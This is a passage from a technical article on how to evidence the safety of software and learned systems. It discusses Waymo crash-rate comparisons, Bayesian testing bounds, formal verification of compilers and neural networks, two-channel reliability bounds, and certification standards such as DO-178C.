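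The units also differ. Kalra and Paddock use a rate of deaths, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo warns that comparing its per-vehicle rate with a human per-crash rate would make its vehicles look twice as bad as they are.

The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about six times per 271 million miles. A fleet with the human rate would have a 1.7 percent chance of being in one fatal crash or none, and a 6 percent chance of being in two or fewer. One additional fatal crash could therefore decide whether the difference is statistically significant. The calculation is rough because Waymo drives a different mix of streets and has since added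 Atlanta.

In its answers to critics, Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation predicts what everyone involved would have done.

### Which crashes count

From 2021 until June 2025, automated-vehicle companies had to report even very minor contact to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. After the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, the regulator added minimum damage thresholds similar to those for police reports. People often don't report minor crashes, and the regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company report and judged whether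 a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. The number of driverless Waymo crashes they counted depended heavily on this judgment.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable to police, or possibly so | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
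| Clearly reportable to police | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares scraped bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report, so it is not a fair estimate. The other two rows depend on the researchers' judgement of short, often partly redacted descriptions. The researchers used the middle row, the cautious choice. They found police involvement in only 42 percent of the "maybe" cases, which suggests that their criteria were not too strict.

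Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes to include unreported ones. Without that adjustment, its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. It makes no adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, where underreporting is probably less common. Any underreporting of those crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo accepts that this lowers its injury rate. Its reply, which is a good one for the overall figure, is that airbags open whether or not a car is occupied, and the reduction in crashes where they open is about the same as the reduction in crashes with injuries.

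These comparisons can't be made for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This method doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that files reports, but it doesn't give crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

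Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that such summary figures can serve as public relations and play down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Crash rates also omit failures that involve no collision, such as a car blocking a fire engine.

### The choice of drivers and roads

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls this standard "way too low" in its title. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a vehicle "safe", but consider the average a legitimate baseline because it describes how people actually drive. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

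Other critics object that the average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although some drivers of new cars are drunk or distracted too.

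Professional drivers are a stricter benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared automated vehicles with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Over about a million miles, Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than the Uber drivers, but Cruise's crashed significantly more often. One company's record is therefore weak evidence about another's, even in the same city.

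It is harder to compare Waymo with human drivers on similar roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. The cities where Waymo operates also have little snow, and Waymo's benchmark does not account for the time of day.

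Waymo adjusts for location by giving more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, or 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly after that correction.

Much of the gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter places where Waymo drives less, so their benchmark is likely too low for Waymo's streets. Using it instead of Waymo's San Francisco benchmark would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 71 percent. The choice of benchmark changes Waymo's advantage by more than the statistical interval suggests, but does not remove it.

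### Software that changes along the way

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. An update can cause regressions, so Littlewood's conservative rule would restart the count with each new version. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study technologies such as emergency braking. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that it assesses each new version separately before release.

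Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far. It is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. The latest figures offer a partial check. Between the updates for March and June 2026, Waymo added 50.7 million miles and 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. It added no serious crashes, which gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. (Police reports that arrive late could still add some.)

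A version on the road for only one month of that quarter would have driven about 17 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate. Even the whole quarter is far too short to compare death rates, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the quarter's mileage.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

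Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only road miles, although companies have other evidence that a car is safe before they put it on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, include that evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible death rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Their method needs only some of that information and assumes the worst case for the rest.

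Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that the death rate is at most ε with probability θ. Many complete beliefs fit this statement. To test a claim that the true rate is no higher than *p*, the method chooses the belief that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. If nobody dies, this belief puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate the assessor's statement allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where an unacceptable vehicle has the best chance of getting through the test without a death. After *n* miles without one, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

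θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)).

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε).

The table takes *p* as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a hundredth of it.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a hundredth of the human one | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence of matching humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
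| 50% | 273 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a worked example with the same result as the fourth row, in which prior evidence reduces the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. The evidence has to be very strong to have this effect. An assessor who is 90 percent confident only that the rate is at most half the human one needs 137 million miles, and starting with even odds on the stronger claim in the example reduces the required driving very little.

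The advantage disappears if people die during the test. With 43 deaths, the method needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods in the 2020 paper's comparison. The worst belief is now one that puts the probability θ at the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. Even one death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so each death counts heavily against the vehicle.

If the assessor in the 69-million-mile case rules out any rate below one death in 10¹⁵ miles, a single death raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the ordinary bound. Raising the lower limit to one death in 10¹² miles reduces the requirement to about 920 million. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on a lower limit that nobody can measure.

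Finding a source for the prior confidence is also a problem. Dong and colleagues, who include Zhao, acknowledge that the earlier work did not discuss this. They offer their estimates of classifier error as one source, but those estimates cover only part of what a car has to do. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian approach wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

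The same researcher defended calculations that assume the car and its use never change. These calculations show what a record could support under the best possible conditions, so a claim that fails even under those conditions is certainly too optimistic. Later work by the group tries to allow for changes in the car or its surroundings.

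## Proof and compliance with standards

When tests or road miles don't give enough confidence in a program, engineers can also prove mathematically that it meets its specification or show that its developers followed a safety standard, although neither measures how often the program fails.

### What a verified program is verified against

A verified program comes with a computer-checked proof that its code meets a formal specification for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tested. The program can still fail people if the specification doesn't describe what they want, the verification tool is unsound, or the operating system or hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes. For example, a proof that a postage program follows its table of rates would not reveal a wrong rate in the table.

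In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. Much of its translation process has been proved correct. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, which they compiled with several compilers and ran. If one compiler's version printed a different result from the majority, they suspected a bug in that compiler.

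Testing compilers by comparing their outputs treats agreement as evidence of correctness, which Knight and Leveson's experiment showed to be risky. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler faults lie in steps that operate on each compiler's own internal representation of the program.

Over three years they reported 325 faults to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert they found six faults that caused silent mistranslations, all in the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. One of them made CompCert mishandle a comparison between −1 and a truth value. Two more faults arose because CompCert's formal description of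 the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the oversized numbers.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the code. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. Csmith found faults in the optimisation steps of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but it doesn't give a failure probability for ordinary use, because Csmith's programs are random and contain no text strings, recursion or floating-point numbers.

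*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers found 16 faults.

| Where the faults were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied an old update again when the network delivered it twice |
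| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol faults, which are common in mature systems without proofs. The three systems total about 108,000 lines, so they have only 0.15 known faults per thousand lines. But the researchers say the parts containing the faults typically have only a few hundred lines. If these parts total 1,000 lines, they have 16 faults per thousand. Testers of a verified system should therefore spend most of their time on the unverified code at its edges.

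### Probability of perfection

A proof is evidence that a program will never fail, which is a different claim from its failing rarely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure. They avoid the word "correct" because software can correctly implement requirements that are wrong. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that a program is perfect can give it at least a 99 percent chance of running for a billion hours without a critical failure. No feasible amount of testing could show a failure rate low enough to support that claim.

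A claim that a program has no faults is plausible mainly for small programs. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) reports that even safety-critical industries regard one fault per thousand lines of code as first class. If faults occur independently at that density, a 100-line program has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The chance is 37 percent for 1,000 lines and 0.005 percent for 10,000. Some faults are harmless, so these figures understate the chance that a program is free of faults that cause critical failures, but a developer would still need very strong evidence to claim that a large program has no faults.

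Tests without failures can provide some evidence that a program is perfect. Suppose an assessor thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 demands. After 4,600 demands without a failure, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50 to 99 percent. If the alternative is a program that fails once in a million demands, the same tests raise that probability only to 50.1 percent.

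Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea to a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe, such as two programs that can each shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex and fails on a share *p*_A of demands. Channel B is simple and has a probability *p*_B of being imperfect. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most

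*p*_A × *p*_B.

Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary versions in this way, because an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. But whether channel B is perfect does not depend on the input, so if *p*_A and *p*_B are known, learning that A failed on one demand does not change the probability that B is perfect.

In practice nobody knows the two numbers, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose the developers are equally likely to have understood the requirements, in which case neither channel ever fails, or to have misunderstood them, in which case A fails once in 500 demands and B has a 2 percent chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the averages, 0.001 and 0.01, gives one in 100,000, but the correct bound is half of 0.002 × 0.02, or one in 50,000.

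Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for any cause that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) · *p*_A · *p*_B.

The table starts with their own example.

| A fails | B is imperfect | Common cause, *C* | Bound on system failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
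| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 9.1 million |

Between the first row and the second, the product of the two probabilities falls a thousandfold, but the bound only halves because *C* dominates it. Littlewood and Rushby report a recommended limit of one in 100,000 for common causes in British civil nuclear systems. The protection system at Sizewell B was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands overall. Littlewood said in a 2007 talk that a tenfold stronger claim for the hard-wired backup made up for the weaker claim for the software, so the overall target stayed the same. With *C* at one in 100,000, no pair of channels could meet that target.

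A system and its separate monitor can also fail from a common cause. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the computer controlling the fuel pumps could no longer send commands, but the system had rated it the healthier of two. A separate monitor could give a low-fuel warning, but another computer blocked the warning unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning.

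The same approach works for continuous operation. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply it to programs that must finish each calculation by a deadline. They propose measuring how often the full program misses deadlines and using mathematical analysis to find the longest time a simpler program could take. If the full program misses one deadline in 1,000 hours, the analysis of the simpler one has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and no common cause makes both programs late, the pair misses at most one deadline in 100,000 hours.

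A learned model could serve as channel A, since the result requires only a failure probability for it. Suppose a delivery drone's learned planner would leave the permitted area on one flight in 100, and a short verified program lands the drone at the boundary. If that program has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the bound is one flight in 10,000 plus *C*. *C* might be large, because both programs could rely on the same satellite receiver. The approach also needs a safe action that a simple program can recognise and carry out, such as landing the drone at the boundary, and a chatbot giving medical advice has no such action.

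### Proofs about neural networks

For a learned model, the commonest target of proof is local robustness. For one particular image *x* and a limit *ε*, the claim is that the network gives the same answer for every image *x′* with

|*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

There are far too many such images to test, so a verifier calculates with ranges instead. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit in the network outputs the brightness and another outputs the brightness minus 0.1. The network labels the image "cat" if the first output is larger than the second. The difference is always 0.1, so the label never changes. But a verifier that tracks only ranges computes 0.4 to 0.6 for the first output and 0.3 to 0.5 for the second, which allows a difference as low as −0.1. It can't prove that the label never changes, because the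 ranges don't record that both outputs depend on the same pixel.

Better tools keep track of such relationships and divide hard problems into cases. In many networks, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a simple linear formula. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools succeed by ruling out most of these combinations without examining each one.

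Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final problems. The size of network that a tool can handle depends on what it has to prove. The 2022 competition included an image network with about 138 million parameters, but a proof about changes to a few pixels is much easier than one about changes to the whole image.

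A robustness proof shows that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes within a set limit. The answer can still be wrong, and the proof does not cover changes outside the limit, such as fog or a different camera angle. If the verifier assumes exact arithmetic, the proof may not hold for the network in use, because the computer running it rounds.

Proofs for individual images can still help estimate how often a network withstands attack. Suppose a verifier proves that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 random test images correctly and that no change within a small limit could alter those answers. The network would then withstand any attack within that limit on about 90 percent of new images from the same source, with a 95 percent interval of 88 to 92 percent. The proofs replace a search for attacks on each image, but the estimate for new images still relies on ordinary sampling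 and on correct labels.

### Two standards and the rates they imply

IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices for each higher safety integrity level. Because each level also has a range of failure rates, developers may infer that following the level 4 practices will give their software a level 4 failure rate.

DO-178C rules out that inference for airborne software, stating that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". An airliner's flight controls may still have to meet the one-in-a-billion target, but for the software in them, certifiers accept compliance with the standard instead of a numerical failure rate.

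Littlewood and Strigini criticised both approaches in 2011. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a level shows about the finished system. They accept that good practices are a reasonable way to build good software, but there is little hard evidence of how much they help. For instance, nobody systematically records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also argue that the practices aim to prevent and remove faults, so compliance is evidence that the software has no faults but little evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

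A band is also incomplete without a confidence level. The 4,600 failure-free demands that support a limit of one failure in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence also support, as Littlewood notes, one in 2,000 at 90 percent and about one in 6,600 at 50 percent. If the standard did not fix the confidence level, a developer could choose the most flattering limit.

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* describes a test-coverage rule in DO-178B as extremely costly, with benefits that studies had yet to confirm. The rule requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For "open the valve if the pressure is high and the pump is on", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true and one with each of them false in turn. The article recommends that developers instead state the critical properties of their system and argue directly that it has them.

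A trained network would satisfy the rule easily, but this would show very little. The code mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so a few inputs may exercise almost every line, whatever the parameters are.

### The practitioners' defence

Daniels and Tudor base their defence of DO-178B and DO-178C on the safety record of airliners, and attribute the remaining danger to the requirements. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway after its software, as required, delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software also followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

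This defence is persuasive about coding, but it leaves out accidents caused by faulty requirements, which matter most for a claim about the whole system. Littlewood cites an estimate, made after the fact, of about one accident attributed to aircraft software per ten million hours for each system. That is an excellent record, but the rate is a hundred times higher than one per billion hours.

Daniels and Tudor want developers to use more formal methods, including for checking requirements. They describe a trial in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in the designs of six automotive functions. Human reviewers found all 48. A formal tool also found them all, plus one that nobody had planted, and generally took 60 to 80 percent less time. The trial is therefore better evidence about speed than about reliability. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes the tool.

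Some standards advise developers to combine separate lines of evidence, such as testing and proof. This usually helps, but Littlewood and a colleague found cases in which favorable evidence lowered confidence. In one, an assessor's confidence in a claim fell from 99.6 to 66.8 percent after more than 17,000 tests without a failure, because such a long run of passes made it more likely that the oracle, which judges whether each test passes, was faulty.

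A simpler case shows how a clean test run can lower confidence in a program and its oracle. Suppose an assessor is 99.6 percent sure that the program fails once in 2,000 demands and that the oracle is sound. The assessor assigns the remaining 0.4 percent to the possibility that the program is bad and the oracle accepts everything. A run of 10,000 tests with no reported failures has a probability of only 0.7 percent if the oracle is sound, but is certain if the oracle accepts everything. After such a run, the assessor's confidence that the oracle is sound and the program has the stated failure rate should fall to about 63 percent.

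### Standards and ratings for learned systems

Standards bodies have begun to adapt these methods to machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions generally. It sorts AI components by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them in full, only with additional measures, or not at all. As a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers road vehicles, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and support them with a structured argument. The specification sets no general limit on a model's error rate.

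In aviation, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires applicants to provide quantified bounds on how well a model's performance carries over from its training data to new data, but the agency does not fix the values. ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, covers the development process for aircraft products that use machine learning.

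Leaving the number to the developer is sensible, because the acceptable error rate for a pedestrian detector depends on what else in the car can prevent a collision. But it also means two compliant models can have very different failure probabilities. Daniels and Tudor's defence is also harder to make for such models. If a detector misses a pedestrian, its developers can't say it implemented its requirements correctly, because nobody wrote requirements that specify the correct output for each image.

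Developers of the most capable general-purpose models rate some risks in words. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", by the harm a model could make possible. The company reports these classifications in the system cards it publishes for new models. Like a software level in DO-178C, a capability level determines which precautions the developer must take and does not imply a failure rate.

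Rating a risk in words can be reasonable when nobody has the data to estimate a probability, but such a rating is difficult to prove wrong. If a developer calls a risk "low" and one conversation in a million then leads to serious harm, it is unclear whether the rating was mistaken. If the developer had instead claimed that fewer than one conversation in ten million would lead to serious harm, a sustained rate of one in a million would clearly show that the claim was too optimistic.
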